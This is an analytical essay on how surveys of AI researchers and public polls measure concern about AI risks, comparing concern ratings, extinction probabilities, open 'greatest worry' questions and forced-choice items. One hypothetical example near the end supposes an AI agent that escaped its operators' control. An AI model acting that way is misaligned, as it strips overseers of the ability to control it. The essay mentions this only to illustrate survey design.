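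By October 2023, AI was already making it easy to spread false information, so some respondents may also have rated that scenario highly because it was happening, and marked down others as speculation. Some may have been more worried because they thought online platforms could fix much of the problem by labelling AI-generated videos but were not acting. Others may have rated engineered viruses highly because they thought too few people were working on the threat, or low because they believed governments had it under control. The survey asked separately about the importance and difficulty of one technical problem, and the value of working on it, but did not ask these questions about any of the eleven scenarios.

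The wording may also have led respondents to use different criteria for different scenarios. Slovic argued that when a question names an outcome, people have little left to judge except its probability. The scenario about wrongly set goals ends in "a catastrophe", so respondents already knew roughly how bad it would be, and their ratings may mostly reflect how likely they thought it was. Almost nobody could doubt that AI would make false information easier to spread, but the question did not mention any damage, so those ratings may mostly reflect how bad respondents imagined the consequences would be. If so, the survey's ranking compares judgements of probability for one scenario with judgements of severity for the other.

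Grace and colleagues seem to forget the ambiguity when they compare their results with opinion polls. About 47% of their respondents had substantial or extreme concern about automation leaving people powerless, while 50% of the public in one poll and 68% in another were concerned about unemployment. Grace and colleagues suggest that more extreme scenarios may seem less likely, which would partly explain the differences. This assumes that concern follows probability, and it does not fit the two polls very well. The 68% figure is for concern about "mass unemployment", and the 50% figure is for concern about the milder "replacement of jobs".

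### Extinction as a probability

The three extinction questions were much more specific, since they asked for the probability of one outcome, human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question, which asked them to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers will eventually exist, and to divide 100% between five possible long-run impacts on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

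| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Long-run impact is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The means are well above the medians because some people gave very high probabilities. IFLScience mistakenly reported the median prediction, 5%, as the mean, which was actually more than three times as high.

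Specifying the outcome removes most, but not all, of the uncertainty about severity. The questions group extinction with disempowerment, which would include a future in which humans survive but have no say over what happens. AI Impacts concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, so the January 2024 headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity were more specific than the question.

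Grace suspects that the share for literal extinction is low, partly because AI researchers often seem to express more concern about other issues. This is weak evidence, since people can be more concerned about other issues for many reasons unrelated to the probability of extinction.

### Why both findings can be true

The 86% for false information and the 5% for extinction can't be compared. The 86% is the share of respondents who chose one of the top two answers on a scale of concern, while the 5% is the median probability that respondents gave for extinction. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that researchers are far more concerned about false information.

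The survey also had no question about how much concern extinction deserves. The closest scenarios on the list were about wrongly set goals and engineered viruses, and neither mentions extinction. The claim that misinformation concerns researchers more than extinction is therefore a guess. It may well be true, even if researchers give extinction or something similar a probability of at least 5%.

Imagine a researcher who is certain that AI will spread false information, expects this to seriously damage elections, and thinks there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone. If she rated concern by probability, she might say that false information deserves extreme concern and extinction only a little. But with a world population of about 8 billion, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths. With the same beliefs, she would probably put extinction first if she rated concern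 by expected harm.

The scale also stops at "extreme". Respondents who thought one scenario a thousand times worse than another could only rate both "extreme" or lower their rating of the second to show a difference. The results therefore don't distinguish people who found two scenarios equally concerning from people who thought one was far worse but rated both "extreme".

Several reports of the survey blurred these distinctions. VentureBeat wrote that the researchers wanted "to gauge top worries in AI" when they asked how likely AI systems were to have certain traits by 2043. One trait was the ability to talk like a human expert on most topics. About 81% of respondents thought this likely, and some of them presumably welcomed it.

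The survey asked researchers how much concern each scenario deserved, not how concerned they felt. But the US political group America's New Majority Project wrote in *Researchers Weigh in on AI Concerns* that 73% "say they are substantially/extremely concerned" about authoritarian rulers using AI. TIME's article *Katja Grace* also wrote that the survey asked researchers how concerned they were. The difference matters because a politician might reassure experts who are anxious, but look into a danger that experts think is underrated.

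### The dispute over the extinction questions

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers objected to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk, and he disliked having to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything.

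That assumption applies to the question about long-run impact, but not to the three about extinction. If it had inflated the answers, the long-run question should have produced the highest probabilities, but it produced the lowest mean. This may be because respondents had to divide 100% between five outcomes and assigned some of it to the good ones.

Dietterich also complained that the survey focused on how much people should worry, when careful risk analysis would be more useful for policy. This objection applies better to the concern item than to the extinction questions, whose answers are at least quantities that a risk analyst could use. But he doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully before answering, and respondents were not asked to justify their numbers.

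Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He objected that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction, what the AI could do or when it would exist, and he feared that such speculation distracts from more urgent problems. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should cover this.

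Her answer justifies asking the question but doesn't address its vagueness. One version did set a time limit, and another named inability to control AI as the cause. But naming the cause raised the estimates when it should have lowered them, perhaps because a described cause makes an event easier to imagine. Adding detail may therefore not make the answers more reliable.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the choice of respondents. The survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, and she suspected that it attracted junior researchers with less email to answer. She was partly right about seniority, as Grace and colleagues found that authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. But of those who did take part, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, compared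 with 58% of all respondents. The figure was lower, at 48%, among respondents with at least 20 years in their field. Including the ethics conferences might have had a larger effect on the concern item, because their participants specialise in subjects such as bias.

Other critics objected that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on existential risk from AI. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the case against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' views varied. In the *FAQ* she adds that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any particular funder. Her replies can't rule out an unconscious influence on the survey's wording, but the questions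 are public, so readers can judge them.

The most serious statistical worry is that 85% of the people contacted did not respond. If those who fear AI were more likely to take part, the results would overstate the typical researcher's estimate. Grace's best answer is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar, so the result does not depend on people with a special interest in the subject. Non-respondents might still have given lower numbers for some other reason, or they might have given higher ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that selection may favour researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

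Finally, respondents might write 5% when they mean something far smaller. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of improbable events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Besides, many respondents gave 10% or more, which would be an odd way to express a tiny chance.

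This is a reasonable defence of the median as a summary of what respondents meant. It doesn't show that their estimates are accurate, and Grace calls them rough guesses. Karger and colleagues also asked forecasters with strong track records for the probability that AI causes extinction by 2100. The forecasters' median was 0.38%, and the median among AI experts in the same study was 3%. With a well-defined question, readers can see what people were estimating, but different groups can still give very different answers.

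### Comparing each person's concern and probability

Grace and colleagues published the anonymised responses, so researchers can compare people's concern about the scenarios with the probability they gave for extinction, a comparison the paper does not report. Whether people received the concern item did not depend on which of the three extinction questions they would see, and about 95% of all respondents answered one of those questions. Roughly 1,280 people should therefore have both rated the eleven scenarios and given a probability of extinction or a similar outcome. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduced a new analysis by Tom Adamczewski, with open-source code that other researchers can use to run their own.

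One test is whether people who gave higher probabilities also rated the scenario about wrongly set goals as more concerning. If many people gave a probability of 1% or less and still answered "extreme", something other than probability must have mattered to them, most likely severity. If concern rose steadily with probability, respondents may have been basing their concern on probability. But a general dislike of AI could also have raised both answers, as the affect heuristic predicts.

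A second test would compare the extinction probabilities given by two groups of respondents. A randomly assigned half rated the eleven scenarios before reaching the extinction questions, while the other half never saw the scenarios. A clear difference between the groups' probabilities would be evidence that reading about the scenarios had changed people's estimates. It could have made AI seem more dangerous in general, or made extinction seem remote beside more familiar problems.

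Neither test shows why false information ranked first. The survey did not ask for the probability of that scenario, or for the severity of any of the eleven. The scenario about wrongly set goals also covers more than the extinction questions, because a catastrophe could kill a million people and leave humanity in control. A respondent who thought extinction almost impossible but a smaller disaster quite likely could answer "extreme" because of probability alone, and that answer would look in the data as if it were based on severity.

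## The University College London survey: what one thing most worries you?

Grace and colleagues gave AI researchers eleven scenarios to rate. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) instead asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. The team concludes that only 3% of AI researchers "prioritise existential risks". About 3% did name existential risk as their greatest worry, but many more could consider it a priority. The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers.

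### The invitations and the answers

The team collected 43,325 AI papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. They identified 165,226 authors, picked 99,516 of them at random and invited them by email, without offering payment. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. 7,595 people started it, 5,318 finished, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. About three-quarters of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and 71% had PhDs.

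Of the 4,260 participants, 3,718 wrote a response to the question about their greatest worry. The team tried sorting the responses with software, but found the results unhelpful and sorted them by hand. One researcher drafted 65 categories from a tenth of the responses, and the team discussed and refined them into a final list of 51. One of these was for responses that did not address the question. Each response could go into up to three categories.

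The most common answers concerned malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came 16th with 3.4%, or roughly 126 people. About 5% of respondents were most worried about hype and 1% about AI progress slowing down, neither of which is a worry about what AI might do to people.

### From the greatest worry to a priority

A question that allows one answer doesn't record a respondent's second choice. Suppose 100 researchers answer such a question. Misuse, misinformation, unemployment and bias get 25 votes each, and all 100 researchers would have put extinction second. Extinction gets no votes, but it would win by 75 to 25 in a two-way vote against any of the other four.

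The score would also be zero if all 100 thought extinction was science fiction. So the 3.4% is compatible with nearly all the other respondents taking existential risk very seriously, or with nearly all of them dismissing it.

In the UCL survey, only 3.8% of the free-text answers were about inequality, barely more than were about existential risk. But when O'Donovan and colleagues asked directly, a large majority of respondents worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others, and that it would benefit some more than others. Someone who saw only the free-text answers might have reported that fewer than 4% of AI researchers prioritise inequality.

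What worries a person most may also differ from what they think should come first. A researcher could think AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction and still answer "misuse", perhaps because she sees misuse every week and extinction feels remote. The UCL result therefore doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey, where the median estimate for the probability of extinction or a similar outcome was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

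How likely people thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was does seem to have influenced some of the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI, a term they left undefined, is inevitable, and 51% agreed that it is. Of those who agreed, 5% named worries about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. But most of those who expected AGI named something else, and the survey can't show whether they thought it would be safe, thought it was a long way off or were more worried by another problem.

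O'Donovan and colleagues recommend that policymakers and researchers work on risks that already cause clear concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". This claim about priority may be right, but supporting it would take evidence about how much harm each risk could do and how much of that harm further work would prevent.

### How the categories affect the 3%

The team counted several worries about advanced AI separately from existential risk:

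| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | The development of superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

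The shares add up to 12%, but some answers may be in two or three of these categories. The group could therefore make up anywhere from 4% of all answers, if every answer in it is in three categories, to 12%, if none is in more than one.

Another group of categories gives a rough idea of how much the five in the table overlap. Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, but O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. If the five overlap to a similar extent, they cover about 11% of answers, slightly more than malicious use, the largest single category.

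It would be wrong to replace "3% fear extinction" with "11% fear extinction". One answer about alignment described people using AI for important decisions without knowing whether it shares their interests, which could be a worry about hospitals or courts. In the sample answer for advanced AI, the respondent calls AGI "the most interesting one", which may not even be a fear. But Grace and colleagues' extinction questions also covered severe disempowerment, so a comparison of the two surveys should probably count at least some of the answers about disempowerment and loss of control.

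Karanam acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. Karanam sorted most of the answers into categories and says that this involved subjective judgement. The team does not report how often a second person would have chosen the same categories.

The categories also mix causes, such as malicious use, with outcomes, such as unemployment and extinction. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a virus that kills everyone is worried about both malicious use and existential risk. If he writes only "bad actors", his answer counts as malicious use, and nobody can tell whether he meant extinction or email scams. Karanam found that few of the people who worried about misuse described a specific case. Malicious use and misuse may therefore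 have come top partly because they are vague enough to cover many harms.

Even the line between those two is unclear. The team defines misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use, but its sample answer is about AI being misused "in the wrong hands", which sounds malicious. If the team had merged the two, the same answers would have produced one category with up to a fifth of the total.

### The case for an open question

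O'Donovan and colleagues had good reasons not to ask for probabilities. They argue that such questions treat AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hide how uncertain and divided those researchers are, and leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. For example, a researcher who wants to talk about corporate power can't do so by estimating the probability of human extinction.

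The criticism is partly right. Grace and colleagues' results show how widely researchers disagree, but a single percentage doesn't show how uncertain each person is, because someone who has studied the question for ten years and someone who is guessing can both answer 5%.

An open question also avoids suggesting answers. Few risk survey designers would have thought to list hype or the public's misunderstanding of AI, yet about one respondent in twenty named each as their greatest worry. When the UCL team asked respondents to tick possible negative impacts on a list, the top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Privacy and training data together made up no more than about 5% of the free-text answers, so a list can bring out concerns that few people would name first.

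The open question is therefore decent evidence of which risks are most on AI researchers' minds. If most of them were preoccupied with extinction, far more than 126 people would probably have mentioned it. But the result isn't evidence against the claim that most of them consider extinction possible and worth preventing.

Grace criticised the survey on other grounds in the AI Impacts *FAQ*, writing about an earlier report of the results. She objected that only 4% of those invited ended up in the analysis, compared with 15% for her own 2023 survey. She also wrote that the UCL team had chosen the population in a way that wasn't transparent, appeared not to have tried to reduce or measure non-response bias, and had excluded a fifth of the completed surveys.

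The 2026 paper answers some of this. It explains where the team got the authors' names and that it drew the invitations at random. It gives a higher response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the 4,260 responses analysed are 4.3% of the invitations. O'Donovan and colleagues compare their rate with the 8% that Bao and colleagues got in a similar survey of AI scientists. They say they used only completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form. This would explain the excluded fifth only if about a thousand people finished the survey without ticking "yes", which seems odd.

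They also accept that the respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative. The direction of any bias is hard to guess. Researchers with strong feelings about the social effects of AI may have been keener to answer, but some of them fear extinction and others are tired of hearing about it. A better sample would have made the 3.4% a more reliable measure of the greatest worry, but the figure still wouldn't have measured priority.

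### The "most important problem" question

Political scientists have argued about a similar question for decades. George Gallup began asking Americans to name the country's most important problem in the 1930s, and the company he founded still does. In July it asked, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). Researchers have often treated the answers as a measure of how important each issue is to the public.

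Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that this confuses two things. An issue is important to people if it affects how they judge politicians. It is a problem if things are going badly, which he measures by the distance between what people want and what they are getting. An important problem has to be both:

important problem = importance × how far things are from what the person wants

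The "most important problem" is the issue whose importance and problem scores have the highest product. Suppose a voter gives national security 9 out of 10 for importance and the economy 6. Security is going fairly well, so it scores only 2 as a problem, while the economy is in trouble and scores 5. The products are 18 for security and 30 for the economy, so she names the economy, although security matters more to her. If the economy then recovers and its problem score falls to 1, its product drops to 6 and she names security, even though neither security nor her opinion of it has changed.

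Wlezien tested the argument on Gallup's results from 1973 to 2000. He measured the state of the economy with an index of leading economic indicators, and the threat to national security with the share of Americans who disliked Russia minus the share who liked it. Together, the two measures accounted for about 73% of the variation in how often people named economic problems, and just under 60% for foreign affairs. The figure for all other problems, such as crime and education, was about 68%, even though neither measure concerns those problems directly. When the economy worsened, fewer people named defence or any of these other problems.

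Changes in importance can explain, at most, the remaining variation. The percentages are rough, since Wlezien had only 28 years of data and had to reuse the 1994 figure for Russia in every later year. But examples of issues crowding each other out are easy to find. In February 2009, during the financial crisis, 86% of Americans named an economic problem. In July 2020 only 9% did, although the pandemic had pushed unemployment above 10% and Americans had surely not stopped caring about the economy.

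The same thing can happen with worries about AI. If somebody solved the problem of misinformation, the researchers who had named it would have to name something else. If some chose extinction, the share naming existential risk would rise even though nobody had become more worried about it.

Asking about the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" may not help. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared the two and found very similar answers, which still mostly reflected how badly things were going. They concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". Jennings and Wlezien (2015) later compared answers about the most important problem in the United States and Britain with what the public wanted governments to spend money on, and found that the two measure very different things. A list of greatest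 worries may therefore be a poor guide to setting a budget.

Larger changes to the question do affect the answers. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans’ Issue Priorities*, randomly gave 906 American adults one of four versions in September 2009:

| Version of the question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
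| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world if nobody acts to prevent it | 10% | 25% |

The environment went from being rarely mentioned to being the most common answer. In a larger experiment with 12 versions of the question, Yeager and colleagues found that asking about the world, asking about the future and adding "if nothing is done to stop it" each affected the answers, while replacing "important" with "serious" did not.

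Some people may expect society to solve a problem that would otherwise be terrible, so Yeager and colleagues added the condition that nothing is done about it. The UCL question specified neither a period nor what people do in the meantime. A researcher who thinks uncontrolled AI would be a disaster, but expects engineers to solve the problem in time, could reasonably have named something else. Yeager and colleagues don't consider the traditional question flawed, and recommend asking a second one alongside it. The UCL survey could likewise have added a question about the future of AI if nobody acts.

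### How often Americans name AI

Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a running table of the answers, had no separate row for AI in September 2026. The closest row, "Advancement of computers/technology", was at 1%. It was also at 1% in April and August, and lower in the other months since March. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

Gallup may have counted some worries about AI under other problems. Someone who fears that AI will take their job could appear under unemployment, which also got 1%, and someone who fears deepfakes of politicians could appear under elections, which got 3%. But Gallup counts more than one answer from each person, and the September answers add up to 133%, so hardly anyone mentioned technology even as an additional problem.

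In the same month, Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. Gallup asked these workers about their own jobs and didn't require them to rank technology against inflation, immigration or the government.

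## Public polls on AI: worry, personal risk and political priority

AI looks like a minor issue when Gallup asks about the country's most important problem, but like a common fear when Gallup asks workers about their own jobs. Separate polls are hard to compare because their samples may differ as well as their questions. But some pollsters ask the same people about AI in several ways.

### One sample, many answers

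For Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers telephoned 1,397 American adults in March. The results included these:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| "How concerned are you about AI" | 80% very or somewhat concerned |
| "How excited are you about AI" | 35% very or somewhat excited |
| Whether AI will do more good or more harm in "your day-to-day life" | 55% more harm |
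| How AI will affect "the number of job opportunities for people" | 70% expect a decrease |
| "How concerned are you that artificial intelligence may make your job obsolete" (employed people only) | 30% very or somewhat concerned |
| Whether the government "is doing enough to regulate the use of AI" | 74% no |

At least a quarter of the sample were concerned about AI but didn't say it would do more harm than good in their own lives. They may have been thinking of other people, or of a small chance of something terrible.

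The first two answers add up to 115%, so at least 15% of people were both concerned and excited. The Pew Research Center instead asks people to weigh the two feelings against each other. Roser (2026) reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that in June 52% told Pew they were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Pew's poll counts someone who is very concerned but even more excited as excited. The "more concerned" share could therefore fall because people have become more excited, even if they are just as concerned as before.

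Roser compared five polls that used random samples and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. This is good evidence that American opinion leans negative overall. The polls' results on extinction vary much more.

In September, interviewers for a second Quinnipiac University poll, also called *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Seventy-three percent were very or somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that they believe there is a risk. He is probably right, since few people are concerned about something they consider impossible, but someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand could also be concerned.

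Questions about what people expect produce much lower figures. According to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of 3,008 registered voters said around the start of June that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. In the same week, The Economist/YouGov (2026) found that 22% of adult citizens agreed that "If anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, then everyone on earth will die", while 50% disagreed and 28% were unsure. Someone could agree with this conditional statement and still think extinction improbable because they expect nobody to build such a system.

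Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out, and they made up a quarter of all voters. Some of them may think that no politician could prevent extinction, expect it long after their own lifetimes, or have put AI third, so the headline's explanation, that they don't care, may not apply to them. AI ranks even lower in open questions. When Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked in June for the most important political issue, the twelve answers listed included climate, at 1%, but not AI.

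*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), a report on a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, makes AI policy look far more urgent. About eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority in the government's approach to AI. They were rating aims within AI policy, not comparing AI with issues such as inflation or immigration, so someone could rate human control as very important and still think AI should be a low priority for the government overall.

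### The public and AI experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the views of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, surveyed for Pew between August and October 2024. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
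| Expect AI to harm them personally | 43% | 15% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | about 60% | 56% |

Experts are just as concerned as the public about bias and inaccurate information, and nearly as likely to fear weak regulation, but they appear much less worried on the general question in the first row. Their answers to that question probably reflect how much good they expect from AI. Among experts, 76% thought it would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

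The experts' optimism doesn't come from a belief that AI will change little, since 62% of them expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. They could expect job losses without being highly concerned, perhaps because they thought the losses would be small or that most people would find other work. Testing this would have required asking them how much harm they expected the job losses to do.

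Pew's experts represent only the people who responded, and other groups of experts can be gloomier. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked the American public and a non-scientific sample of experts how AI would affect various parts of life by 2040. Among the experts, 70% expected a mostly negative effect on wealth inequality, compared with 37% of the public. For politics and elections, the figures were 67% and 51%. On employment, however, the public was again more pessimistic, by 55% to 43%. Whether experts worry less than the public therefore depends on the risk and on who counts as an expert.

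The public has also become more pessimistic about jobs since 2024. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share expecting fewer jobs had risen in every age group by June 2026. It rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%.

### Risks to oneself and to other people

In Quinnipiac's March poll, most people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but most workers were not concerned about their own. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at the university, said people seem readier to predict a tougher job market than to imagine losing out in it themselves. An Economist/YouGov poll found a similar difference. In that poll, 17% expected AI's effects on the US economy to be mostly or entirely positive, and 41% mostly or entirely negative. For AI's effects on them personally, the figures were 37% and 35%. Part of the difference may come from the answer choices, since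 only the question about the economy had a middle option.

Such gaps can arise even when nobody is mistaken. If AI eliminates one job in ten, people who predicted fewer jobs will have been right, and so will the nine in ten workers who expected to keep theirs. To detect a mistake, a pollster could ask workers to estimate both their own chance of losing their job to AI and the average worker's chance. Across a representative sample, the two estimates should match on average. If workers rate their own risk lower on average, they are underestimating it or overestimating everyone else's.

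The size of the gap also depends on who is counted. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 58% of adults expected AI to have a negative impact on employment over ten years, while 29% were worried about AI taking their own job or some of their hours. But 30% of the sample were not working. Among those who were, about 41% were worried. That is higher than the 30% in Quinnipiac's poll, possibly because Annenberg's question included a cut in hours.

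Psychologists have found a similar pattern with many other hazards. *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (Sjöberg, 2002) distinguishes *personal risk*, the risk to oneself, from *general risk*, the risk to people in general. People rate most risks as smaller for themselves than for others. The difference tends to be largest for hazards that people feel they can control; it is large for smoking and small for nuclear power. For example, a man may think he could easily drink less but doubt that his neighbours could or would.

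In the spring of 1999, Sjöberg and his colleagues surveyed a representative sample of Swedes about the risks of information technology, including computer viruses and credit card fraud on the internet. Of those contacted, 65.7% responded to the 25-page questionnaire. Respondents rated the risks as clearly larger for other people than for themselves, as people do with smoking and drinking. Sjöberg had expected little difference, because earlier studies had mostly found that people rate the personal and general risks of technologies about the same.

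He concluded that people believed they could protect themselves. This is plausible, especially as 40% of respondents avoided e-mail and the internet altogether. But he partly inferred this from the gap itself, which resembled the gaps for hazards where people feel in control.

If control explains the gap between personal and societal risk ratings, the gap should vary widely between AI risks. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 56% of Americans were confident that they could tell a real video from an AI fake, though 28% had shared a video they later learned was AI-generated. Many people may therefore see deepfakes as a danger mainly to others. Nobody can avoid human extinction by being careful, so its personal and societal ratings should be close. A poll about risks to "you" could then rank deepfakes well below extinction while a poll about risks to "society" ranked them above it, even if respondents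 to both believed the same things. Sjöberg reports such a reversal in a study of food risks.

In the question "How concerned are you about AI?", the word "you" specifies who is concerned but not who is in danger. Sjöberg found that people seem to rate the general risk when a question leaves this open. A high level of concern on such a question is therefore weak evidence that people feel personally threatened.

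Whose risk a question covers also affects how well the answers predict what people want governments to do. According to Sjöberg, demand for action follows general risk for hazards such as smoking, but personal risk for technologies over which people feel little control. He therefore advises researchers who study policy to specify whose risk they are asking about. His prediction for information technology is hard to reconcile with this pattern. He had grouped it with smoking, where general risk drives demand, yet he expected weak demand for action because people saw little risk to themselves. Pollsters can't assume which kind of risk will matter for AI, so they should ask about both.

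Economist/YouGov polling on the Ebola outbreak in East Africa came closer to this. In response to one question, 44% thought it likely that the outbreak could spread to the United States. A separate question asked how worried people were about experiencing the virus personally, considering "both your risk of contracting it and the seriousness of the illness", and 31% were worried. The second question still combines probability and severity, but its wording explicitly asks respondents to consider both and specifies that the risk is their own.

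### Is worry a fixed budget?

Critics of warnings about extinction often say that such warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. One version of this claim assumes that people have what psychologists call a "finite pool of worry", so more concern about one danger leaves less for others.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about the immediate harms than about the catastrophic risks.

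This is good evidence against the idea that any new worry must displace an old one. It is weaker evidence about years of news coverage, which could have effects that a few headlines don't. Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones, according to the University of Zurich. The experiments also don't show whether warnings about extinction divert money or legislators' time, which are limited. For example, a parliamentary committee could spend all its hearings on extinction even if every voter were still worried about biased hiring software.

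Hoes wrote in a post about the paper that people "consistently prioritize current threats" (quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*). But the participants rated their concern, not which threats should come first.

A later trend fits the experiments. YouGov found in 2025 that concern about AI ending the human race had increased since March, and that slightly more people were very concerned about particular effects of AI. The share who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell, but that is a forecast, not a worry. The trend is weaker evidence than the experiments because many other things changed over the same months, and the extra worry about AI could have replaced worry about something unrelated to AI. The affect heuristic could also make concerns about AI rise together.

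Hoes and Gilardi could find this result only because people could say they were concerned about both kinds of risk. Quinnipiac's September poll instead asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. In that poll, 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents, but these figures don't show how concerned people were about each.

Suppose a woman's level of concern is 7 out of 10 for human misuse of AI and 6 for AI agents. After she reads about an agent that escaped its operators' control, her concern rises to 8 for misuse and 9 for agents. Two rating questions would show that she is more concerned about both. In the forced choice, she would switch from misuse to agents, and a reader might conclude that warnings about agents had distracted her from misuse. If her concern about both had instead fallen by three points, her choice would not have changed.

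Ratings can rise together until people reach the top of the scale, but in a forced choice, one answer can gain only if fewer people choose the other or have no opinion.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said the September results showed Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. More people leaned that way in the forced choice, but the question didn't measure how strongly. At least a quarter of the whole sample chose that answer and were also concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

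### What polls of concern are good for

People know best what they are willing to accept. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community by 65% to 24%, and 80% would not take a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor. Even if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% would want both to be involved. A hospital that ignores this preference could lose its patients' trust, whether or not doctors think the preference wise.

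These attitudes can change quickly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed most of the same people twice, about four months apart, and opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%.

Polls can also measure demand for regulation. It is better to ask about this directly, since people who are concerned about AI may not want new rules. In September, 86% told Quinnipiac they supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development". Because the question mentions slower development, it is more useful to a government than another question about concern. The result doesn't show how much delay people would accept, whether they would vote on the issue, or whom they trust to write the rules. In the poll Labow reports, 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job of handling AI.

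Campaigners use polls to decide how to talk about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who mostly work for advocacy groups, argue that warnings of extinction have not kept people mobilised for long, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. If they are right, this can help campaigners choose their messages, but it has no bearing on which danger is greater, because a risk can be hard to dramatise and still kill people.

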